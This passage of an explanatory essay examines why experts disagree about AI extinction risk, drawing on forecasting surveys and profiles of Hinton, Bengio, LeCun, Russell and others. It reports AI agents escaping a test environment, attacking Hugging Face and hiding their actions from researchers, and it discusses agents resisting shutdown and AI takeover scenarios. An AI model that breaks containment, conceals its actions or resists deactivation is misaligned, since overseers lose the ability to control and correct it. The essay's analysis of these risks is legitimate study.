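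Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain the gap. Participants also did not expect events before 2030 to close it. One of the best cruxes was whether the testing organisation ARC Evals, now called METR, would find by then that AI systems could operate autonomously, including by avoiding deactivation. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

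The effect of a crux follows from a rule of probability. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no).

The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a fairly informative crux. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%. The other answer would raise it to 29.7%. A comparable crux for a sceptic who starts at 1% would move the estimate to about 3.4% or 0.4%. Even an informative answer could therefore leave their estimates far apart.

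Much of the disagreement was about how soon AI would cause harm and how severe that harm would be. When the question covered the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to become far more capable than people in every relevant area and how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction. They also disagreed about whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI and how well society would respond to the danger.

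These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when many large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. The groups also disagreed about how far to trust long theoretical arguments. If an argument has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 33%. A sceptic may therefore give such arguments little weight, while a concerned participant may reply that disaster could happen in other ways even if one step fails.

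Better information on one side can't easily explain this result, at least not information that people can put into words. The result fits both of the other explanations, that participants learned their starting points from the people around them or that they chose communities where others already shared them.

For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this could be conformity but thinks it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. That would be reasonable, but people decide whose reasoning to trust partly by community. Two groups could therefore respond sensibly to their peers and still disagree for a long time, because each would wait for its own members to change their minds.

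### An audience that chose to attend

A short public event at Harvard University changed its audience's views more than eight weeks of debate had changed those of the sceptics and the concerned group. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Soares argue that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on this danger. He spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions.

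Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their median probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents chose ranges rather than exact figures, which exaggerates the change in the median. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
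|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

This audience had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, and its estimates were high from the start, so its views don't represent those of AI researchers or the public. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group or later survey, so it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments or how long it lasted.

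Before the event, people who knew more about the subject gave estimates no higher or lower than others did. In Field's survey, by contrast, people more familiar with the subject were more concerned. Newcomers then changed their estimates the most, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. If a community does shape its members' beliefs about AI risk, it may do so mainly when they first encounter the subject, in which case surveys of established researchers would come too late to observe it.

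## The public record of prominent researchers

Most surveys record each researcher's views only once. Prominent researchers leave decades of papers, books and interviews, which often show when they changed their minds and what reasons they gave. A single career can show that a particular kind of change happens, but not how common it is.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. All three worked on neural networks when few others did. LeCun did postdoctoral research with Hinton, and in 2015 the three wrote a well-known review of deep learning together. Their similar training has not led them to agree about AI's risks. LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about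 human extinction*.

Seniority doesn't explain the split either. Hinton finished his PhD in 1978, LeCun in 1987 and Bengio in 1991. If career length alone made researchers steadily more or less worried, LeCun's level of concern would be between Hinton's and Bengio's, but he is less worried than both.

Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. In October 2026 he told the *Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In an interview the year before, he had called such numbers "gut feelings" (transcribed in Digital Watch 2025, *Are we creating alien beings?*). *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy 2026) reports that he also thinks AI systems are close to developing their own successors without human help.

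Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about AI in the spring of 2023, aged 75, and left Google. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. According to MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain, but GPT-4 was starting to do commonsense reasoning and held far more knowledge than any person, with far fewer connections than a brain has. Another of his reasons was that copies of a model can share what they learn.

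This sharing works because the copies start with identical weights. Suppose *K* copies each study different data, and copy *k* works out *g*ₖ, the direction in weight space that would increase its errors fastest. All the copies can then make the same change:

new weights = old weights − η × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ) ÷ *K*,

where the sum covers every copy and η is a small step size. With a thousand copies, each studies a thousandth of the data but learns from all of it. No two brains have the same connections, so people have to pass on what they know much more slowly, mostly in words.

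Hinton changed his mind mainly about capability. In a 2015 *New Yorker* article, he said that human-level AI would come no sooner than 2070 and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. He was therefore already pessimistic about its effects when he decided in 2023 that it would arrive much sooner. His warning goes only partly against his own interest, since it implies that his life's work has succeeded beyond his expectations.

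Bengio dates his change of view to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In his open letter to AI researchers, *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he writes that he realised then that the field was much closer than he had assumed to systems nobody knows how to control. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that he and other researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He now wants development to slow down, and RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports that he wants guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls.

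In his letter, he also describes something close to paradigm attachment in himself. He writes that he minimised his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work could do harm, and he calls this "motivated reasoning". The bias he describes lowered his estimate of risk, whereas critics who accuse researchers of attachment usually mean that it distorts their views on capability. His account is plausible, but he is urging others to stop being complacent, as he did, which gives him a reason to portray his earlier self as biased. He also has a new commitment to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It has won more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments and would have a weaker case for support if the danger were small.

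LeCun has not changed his mind about the risk of extinction from AI. In 2023 he called the idea of an AI takeover preposterous, and in 2026 he told Forlini that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He expects machines to surpass people eventually but considers language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In a speech in Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams while robots still struggle with chores that ten-year-olds can do without training, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026).

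LeCun's alternative is a *world model*, a network that predicts how the physical environment will change if the system takes a particular action. He set out the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and developed it in later talks. Given the present state *s* and a possible action *a*, the system predicts the next state, *s*′ = *P*(*s*, *a*). It repeats this for whole sequences of actions and carries out the sequence with the lowest total cost, where

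total cost = cost of failing at the task + cost of breaking a guardrail.

This design connects LeCun's views on capability and risk. If a machine can act only on plans it has scored this way, engineers can build safety limits into the scoring. Critics can reply that nobody knows how to write a scoring rule that covers everything people care about, and that the machine's predictions may fail in the unfamiliar situations where the limits matter most.

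Loyalty to his own line of research might explain why LeCun doubts language models, but loyalty to neural networks in general cannot, since language models are their greatest commercial success. He also has money at stake, because he left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. In June 2026 he was raising $1 billion for it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*. But he was already arguing by 2016 that machines should learn mainly by predicting the world, so the company cannot have caused this belief, though it may make it harder to give up.

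### One incident, three readings

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Hinton stressed that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and had conspired to hide their actions from researchers (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Bengio called the recent incidents a preview of losing control of AI.

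LeCun and Bengio disagree partly about what counts as following instructions. Someone had told the agents to find a way to exploit a software flaw, which supports LeCun's description. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes agents coordinating towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Both descriptions can be true if the agents pursued an assigned goal by means that nobody had requested.

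The incident is weak evidence for either side, because bad security would allow such an attack whether or not capable agents are inherently hard to control. A better test is whether incidents continue once containment improves. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. That counts somewhat against LeCun, although he could answer that the new safeguards were also badly designed.

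Hinton and LeCun also disagree about where harmful goals would come from. In the interview that Digital Watch transcribes, the journalist Nicholas Thompson relayed LeCun's view that people would have to design bad intentions into a system. Hinton answered that an agent with any goal has a reason to seek power and stay switched on. He accepts that greater intelligence could help an agent interpret its task. He told the *Atlantic* that a moderately intelligent agent told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that nobody had meant that. But he thinks present systems mainly pursue the goals they receive, so understanding what people want would not be enough to make them safe.

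### Hofstadter and Mitchell

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, are a comparison from outside deep learning. They developed Copycat, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, most people say that *ijk* should change to *ijl*, but *xyz* is harder because no letter follows *z*. Copycat runs many small procedures that propose, strengthen and discard descriptions of the letters until a coherent answer emerges. Hofstadter and Mitchell thought intelligence depended on flexible concepts of this kind, so one would expect them to have doubts about language models.

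Hofstadter had such doubts until 2022. That June he wrote in *The Economist* about absurd questions he and a colleague had put to GPT-3, an early large language model. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. He concluded that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

A year later he reversed his view. In a podcast interview in mid-2023, aged 78, he said that watching his core beliefs collapse was traumatic and that he feared AI would soon leave humanity far behind. He had believed that deep thought needed loops that let a mind reflect on itself, and he was astonished at what networks that pass signals in only one direction could do.

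Hofstadter had voiced fears about AI years before his reversal. Mitchell's 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence* opens with him telling Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified. He feared that creativity and emotion would turn out to be easy to mechanise, and by 2023 he thought this might be happening.

Mitchell, who shared his training and much of his research, did not follow him. In a public debate in June 2023, she and LeCun argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who held that AI poses an existential threat. She is more concerned about harms from unreliable systems that people trust too much.

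Her recent research helps explain her caution about capability. In 2025 she and her colleagues gave AI models puzzles in which a hidden rule changes one coloured grid into another, and asked them to produce the new grid and state the rule. When the grids were in text form, the best model matched or exceeded people's accuracy. Most of its stated rules captured the intended concepts, but its rules relied on superficial features, such as the numbers that stood for colours, more often than people's did. This difference could not be seen from the accuracy scores alone. A model could still be very useful, or dangerous, without reasoning as people do.

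### Marcus, Brooks and Sutton

Gary Marcus trained as a cognitive scientist under Steven Pinker in the early 1990s, studying how children learn the rules for past tenses. His scepticism about neural networks closely fits that background. In a 1998 paper he described a small network that learned to copy binary numbers. Its training examples were all even, and so ended in 0, and it got the last digit wrong when given an odd number.

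Backpropagation leaves a weight unchanged whenever the unit that feeds it outputs 0. The unit for the last digit output 0 throughout training, so the network could not learn what a 1 in that position meant. A person would probably have guessed the rule "copy the number". Marcus concluded that a mind needs explicit variables, as in "for any *x*, output *x*".

He still holds a version of this view. In September 2025 he argued in *The New York Times* that scaling up language models would not produce general intelligence and that researchers should draw on ideas from cognitive science. Modern networks learn from far more varied data than his example did, so a failure in 1998 is by itself weak evidence of what they can do now. He may have kept this view for almost three decades because he identified a lasting weakness, or because he is attached to his first diagnosis.

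Marcus nevertheless signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In an essay that month, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he explained that he had not changed his mind about language models. He thought unreliable systems could do great harm if enough people used them or if criminals did. He has generally considered human extinction unlikely.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks abandoned one paradigm early in his career. His 1981 doctoral research used symbolic models of objects for computer vision, but by the mid-1980s he was building robots without any central model of the world. Their control was divided into layers, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer might steer a robot away from obstacles while another made it wander. Brooks later helped found the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

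Rodney Brooks expects slow progress in the physical world and has long argued that people should see AI as a tool rather than a threat. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous by learning from videos of people, because videos do not record touch. The hairless skin of each human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch. Yann LeCun came from a different tradition but also sees the physical world as the main gap, so attachment to any one school cannot explain that objection. However, both men have founded companies that depend on physical tasks being important.

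Richard Sutton's case seems the most surprising of the three. He helped create reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions work. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Many supporters of large language models cite the essay, but in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called these models a dead end.

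He objected that language models learn to predict what a person would say, while an agent that learns from experience finds out what happens when it acts. On this view, training on human text is another way of relying on human knowledge, and *The Bitter Lesson* predicts that something better will replace it. AI companies now also train language models by reinforcement learning, which partly answers the objection, though a released model's weights usually stay fixed during use.

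Sutton expects AI to become far more capable than people and to succeed them as the most powerful form of intelligence. He thinks people should prepare for this succession and need not fear it. Bengio and Sutton could therefore agree on the probability that people lose control and still disagree about whether to call it a catastrophe.

### Stuart Russell

Stuart Russell, who finished his PhD in 1986 and co-wrote the field's standard textbook, works in the tradition of logic and probability. He is among the best-known people warning about AI, although one might expect him to be relaxed about it if researchers from older traditions tended to play down neural networks.

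His training shaped his view, because his argument starts from the theory of rational agents. A machine that optimises an objective will often push anything the objective omits to an extreme value if doing so helps even slightly. A machine whose only goal is to make a factory productive has no reason to protect the river beside it. Such omissions do more harm as the machine gets better at optimising.

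Russell's proposed remedy comes from the same theory. He and three colleagues analysed it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for an owner who knows the true value and will stop a harmful action, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving the owner able to switch it off, provided the owner judges well. A robot that was certain of its objective would gain nothing by waiting.

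Russell doubted the leading method in AI but was very concerned about where the field was heading. In the first edition of his textbook, in 1995, he asked what would happen if AI succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he dates his public warnings, which were not prompted by language models, to a 2013 talk. In March 2025 he told *New Scientist* that the vast investment in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him and that the benefits of scaling had plateaued. That October he backed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it.

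### The cases together

| Researcher | PhD | Tradition | View on capability | View on risk | Change and stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | 1975 | Models of analogy | AI may soon far surpass people (2023) | Fears AI will eclipse humanity (2023) | Reversed in 2023; networks did what he had thought impossible for them |
| Hinton | 1978 | Neural networks | AI will soon be much smarter than people | 10–20% chance of extinction | Changed in 2023; GPT-4's abilities and the way copies share learning |
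| Brooks | 1981 | Symbolic vision, then robotics | Progress will be slow, especially in robots | AI is a tool, not a threat | No reversal on AI risk |
| Sutton | 1984 | Reinforcement learning | AI will surpass people, but not through language models | AI will succeed people, who need not fear it | No reversal; says his principle counts against language models |
| Russell | 1986 | Logic and probability | Scaling is not enough, but superhuman AI is possible | Very worried | Public warnings since 2013; machines may pursue badly specified objectives |
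| LeCun | 1987 | Neural networks | World models are needed | Not worried about extinction | No reversal |
| Mitchell | 1990 | Models of analogy | High scores can hide shallow reasoning | Worried mainly about nearer harms | No reversal |
| Bengio | 1991 | Neural networks | Dangerous capabilities are close | Wants a slowdown and international controls | Changed after ChatGPT; progress was faster than he had assumed |
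| Marcus | 1993 | Cognitive science, with symbols | Language models are not enough | Worried mainly about misuse and unreliability | No reversal on language models; backed a pause in 2023 |

Neither seniority nor paradigm determines a researcher's view. The four researchers most worried about losing control to AI finished their PhDs in 1975, 1978, 1986 and 1991, and the other five finished theirs between 1981 and 1993. Hofstadter and Hinton, who have the longest careers, made two of the three clear reversals, the opposite of what Planck would have predicted. Researchers who shared a tradition also disagreed, both in deep learning and in research on analogy.

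Researchers' training may still have a weaker influence on their views, and the table contains slight evidence of this. LeCun, Marcus, Mitchell, Brooks and Sutton all think that current language models lack something important, and each names something close to their own speciality: world models, symbols, abstraction, physical skill and learning from experience, respectively. Either attachment or selection could produce this pattern, since people tend to spend their careers on whatever they think intelligence most needs. At most a few of the five can be right that their own ingredient is decisive, unless AI needs several of these ingredients.

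Nine famous people are also unrepresentative of the profession. They are well known partly because they take clear positions, and debate organisers and journalists look for people who disagree. Journalists report on a pioneer who turns against his own invention at 75, but not on the hundreds of his contemporaries whose views stayed the same. The two late reversals show that senior researchers can change their minds, but not how many do.

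The reasons people give may not be the real causes either. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they had chosen for quality, and almost all denied that position could have affected them. Researchers may likewise be sincere but mistaken about why they changed their minds.

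Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all revised their views within about eight months of ChatGPT's release. These dates are hard to misremember, and they fit the researchers' claim that new systems prompted the change. But worrying about AI also became much more respectable in those months, so some researchers who had been privately worried may have felt free to say so. That explanation is less likely for these three, since each says he previously believed something different.

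## Repeated forecasts and their accuracy

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter publicly changed their minds, but these three cases cannot show how many of their colleagues did the same. Surveys that ask the same question in different years can show how far opinion across the field has moved, and a few have questioned the same people again. Comparing forecasts with outcomes as deadlines pass can also show whose forecasts were right.

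### Dividing a change into conversion and replacement

A short formula divides a change in a field's average opinion into conversion and replacement. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the average answers, in a first and second survey, of people who were in the field both times. Let *E* be the average among people who joined in between and *L* the average among people who left. If joiners make up a share *e* of the second group and leavers a share *l* of the first, the overall average changes by

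(1 − *e*)(*A*₂ − *A*₁) + *e*(*E* − *A*₁) − *l*(*L* − *A*₁).

The first term is conversion. The other two are replacement, through entry and exit.

In an invented example, a field has 100 researchers, of whom 80 stay and 20 leave before the next survey. In the first survey, the 80 expect HLMI in 2060 on average and the 20 expect it in 2070, so the overall average is 2062. By the second survey, the average among the 80 has moved to 2055, and 120 newcomers with an average of 2050 have joined. The new overall average is 2052, ten years earlier than in the first survey.

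| Source of the change | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers change their minds | 0.4 × (2055 − 2060) | −2 years |
| Newcomers join | 0.6 × (2050 − 2060) | −6 years |
| Leavers go | −0.2 × (2070 − 2060) | −2 years |

The researchers who stayed moved their forecasts by five years, but they make up only 40% of the enlarged field, so their changes of mind account for two years of the ten-year shift in the average. The two averages alone cannot distinguish this field from one in which nobody joined or left and everyone moved their forecast by ten years.

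### From 2060 to 2047 in fourteen months

In the AI Impacts surveys, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060. By October 2023, about 14 months after the 2022 survey, it had moved to 2047. The forecast for the full automation of labour shifted even further between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2164 to 2116.

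The formula for conversion and replacement applies to the surveys' average probabilities, not these headline dates. In the 2022 survey, the average probability of HLMI was 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060, so it was probably about 35% by 2047. In the 2023 survey, the average probability by 2047 was 50%, about 15 percentage points higher.

Retirement can explain very little of this. If careers last 40 years, about 3% of researchers retire in 14 months. Even if all of them had given HLMI no chance of arriving by 2047, their departure would have raised the average only from 35% to 36%.

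The arrival of new researchers is a more plausible explanation for the change in forecasts, because the field was growing fast. Half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area for five years or less. If their starting dates were evenly spread, about 12% of all respondents had started since the 2022 survey. Even if all of these newcomers had been certain that HLMI would exist by 2047, and nobody else had changed their mind, the average probability would have reached only 43%, or 48% if newcomers made up 20% of respondents. Real newcomers were surely less certain, and the 2023 survey found no significant link between time in the field and forecasts of HLMI.

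Surveying more conferences in 2023 doesn't explain the shift either, because Grace and colleagues found very similar opinions among respondents from the two conferences covered in 2022.

Most of the shift therefore probably came from people changing their minds. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between the two surveys and may have prompted the change. But the surveys did not follow individuals, and fewer than one in five people invited to each survey replied. If ChatGPT's release changed who wanted to answer questions about AI, that could explain some of the shift instead.

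Researchers changed their forecasts of nearer events much less. For the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, 21 forecasts moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. Respondents expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so there was less room for the dates to move.

The 13-year fall is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two wordings of the HLMI question in 2023, but both surveys used both wordings, so wording cannot have caused the fall. Even with the wording that produced later dates, HLMI was forecast to be 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for the combined forecast in 2022.

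### The 2019 survey and the people asked twice

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues invited all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences to take a survey, mostly in autumn 2019. Of these, 524 replied and 296 gave usable forecasts. Respondents forecast when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, an easier target than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. When the researchers reanalysed the answers from the 2016 survey with the same method, they got 2058.

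In 2019, respondents were slightly less worried than in 2016. Their median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 2%, down from 5%.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how the logarithm of each person's forecast varied with several characteristics at once. The table gives the main results from their fullest model, where a negative number means an earlier predicted date.

| Characteristic | Estimate | Standard error |
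|---|---|---|
| Years since undergraduate degree | −0.070 | 0.087 |
| Citations (logarithm) | 0.084 | 0.113 |
| Works in academia | 0.176 | 0.177 |
| Familiarity with AI safety | 0.145 | 0.107 |
| Undergraduate degree in Asia instead of North America | −0.495 | 0.230 |
| Asked for years instead of probabilities | −0.570 | 0.195 |

The estimates in the first four rows are all smaller than about twice their standard errors, so they are compatible with no effect. Researchers further from their first degree gave slightly earlier dates, whereas more senior respondents in 2016 gave slightly later ones, as one would expect if seniority had little effect. Academics' forecasts were about 19% longer than other people's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% shorter to 69% longer, so the data are also compatible with a large difference between workplaces.

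The estimates in the last two rows correspond to forecasts about 39% and 43% shorter. Zhang and colleagues say the wording made forecasts 57% shorter, but *e*^−0.570 is about 0.57, so the forecasts were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. They also warn that none of their significant results would remain significant under Holm's correction, a stricter standard for studies that test many variables and so are likely to find some links by chance. The effect of wording is still credible because they assigned the wordings at random and the AI Impacts surveys found the same effect.

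Zhang and colleagues also recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and believed they were the first to do this for forecasts of AI progress. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable earlier answers. This group's combined forecast on the original HLMI question moved from 2062 to 2076.

Since these were the same people, the change cannot have come from some researchers replacing others. But it was not statistically significant, and it depended on how the question was worded. People who gave probabilities for fixed years became more doubtful (*p* = 0.03), while those who gave years for fixed probabilities showed no clear change (*p* = 0.86).

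If the change was real, it would be consistent with researchers growing more sceptical with experience, while newcomers who gave earlier dates kept the field's average near 2060. But the newly invited researchers answered a question about an easier target. If they had answered the original question, they might also have given a later date than the 2016 one, which would mean that the whole field, newcomers included, had become more sceptical. Forty-nine people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

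Researchers can revise their timelines in either direction. The matched group appeared to become more doubtful between 2016 and 2019, which also makes it harder to treat the fall in 2023 as part of a steady trend.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

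Many questions ask each expert for a range of possible outcomes as well as a central forecast. This allows Murphy and colleagues to separate uncertainty from disagreement:

total variance = average variance of each expert's own forecast + variance of the experts' central forecasts.

For example, suppose half the experts expect AI to assist with 20% of working hours by some date and half expect 40%, and each expert's own forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance within experts is 10² = 100. The central forecasts are each 10 points from their average of 30, so the variance between experts is also 100. Uncertainty and disagreement each make up half of the total variance. The real split across LEAP's questions was similar, with 49% within individuals and 51% between them.

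Only the second part, disagreement, could come from differences in background, and profession explained little of it. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 20. A few of the differences may be real, but the comparisons overlap, and no profession was consistently more or less confident about AI.

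This result seems at odds with the interviews in which researchers at frontier companies saw a clearer path to automated AI research than academics did. Only about a quarter of LEAP's industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so combining all the industry experts may hide a difference between those at the leading companies and the rest. The leaders of the frontier companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most panellists expected slower progress. The panel's published results do not compare experts by seniority or by the methods they learned.

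The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, corrected its account of one question from the first wave. The white paper originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario for AI progress. The question had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose that scenario in 2030.

These can be quite different numbers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best estimate of the percentage is

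0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

Another expert could answer 26% because he is sure progress will be moderate and expects a quarter of his colleagues to misjudge it. Some respondents may also have misread the question, so the 23% is a poor measure of what the experts believed. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in the white paper and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel. The mistake does not affect the comparison between professions, which rests on many other questions.

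LEAP's eighth wave, conducted in April and May 2026 and published in June, repeated a question from its first wave about nine months earlier. Panellists estimated the probability that AI's impact by 2040 would reach various levels on a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the changes among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times.

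| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |

All of this movement came from people changing their minds, and most of it was modest. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. The average rise was small partly because these rises and falls offset each other. Superforecasters moved further than experts did, and the two groups ended up closer together.

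In the same wave, panellists answered questions about AGI, defined as commercially available AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the median forecast for when they would agree was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Panellists may have expected AGI itself earlier, since these dates also depend on when their colleagues would recognise it.

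### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, frequently publishes revised forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

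The November revision was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term describes an AI so capable that a company that had it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

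They attribute the change to an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Progress at 1.3 times the historical rate would be much weaker evidence of a runaway process than progress at 3 times the historical rate.

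Others revised their forecasts in the same month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes similar changes by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also notes that many people remain sceptical.

These are clear cases of conversion, since named people replaced their own earlier forecasts. But the cases are not independent, because many of these forecasters were responding to the same METR estimate and they read one another's work. If the estimate is wrong, their forecasts will tend to be wrong together. These forecasters also publish timelines for a living or as a serious pursuit, so their revisions are little evidence of how the average AI researcher responded.

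The AI Futures Project's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, so changes they had expected in 12 months would take about 18. By July 2026, with more data, their estimate was 75%. Most of their qualitative predictions, however, were on schedule.

### Forecasts that have come due

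The most striking recent miss was in mathematics. The combined forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for the seven Millennium problems in 2000, and only one had been solved by the time of the survey.

AI reached this milestone in about three years. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof checkers accepted every step. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium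 problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids.

LEAP's experts had been closer. In 2025 their median probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 was 60%. But a quarter of them put it below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score,

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The median forecast scores 0.16. The most doubtful quarter score more than 0.49, worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50%, and the most confident quarter score less than 0.04.

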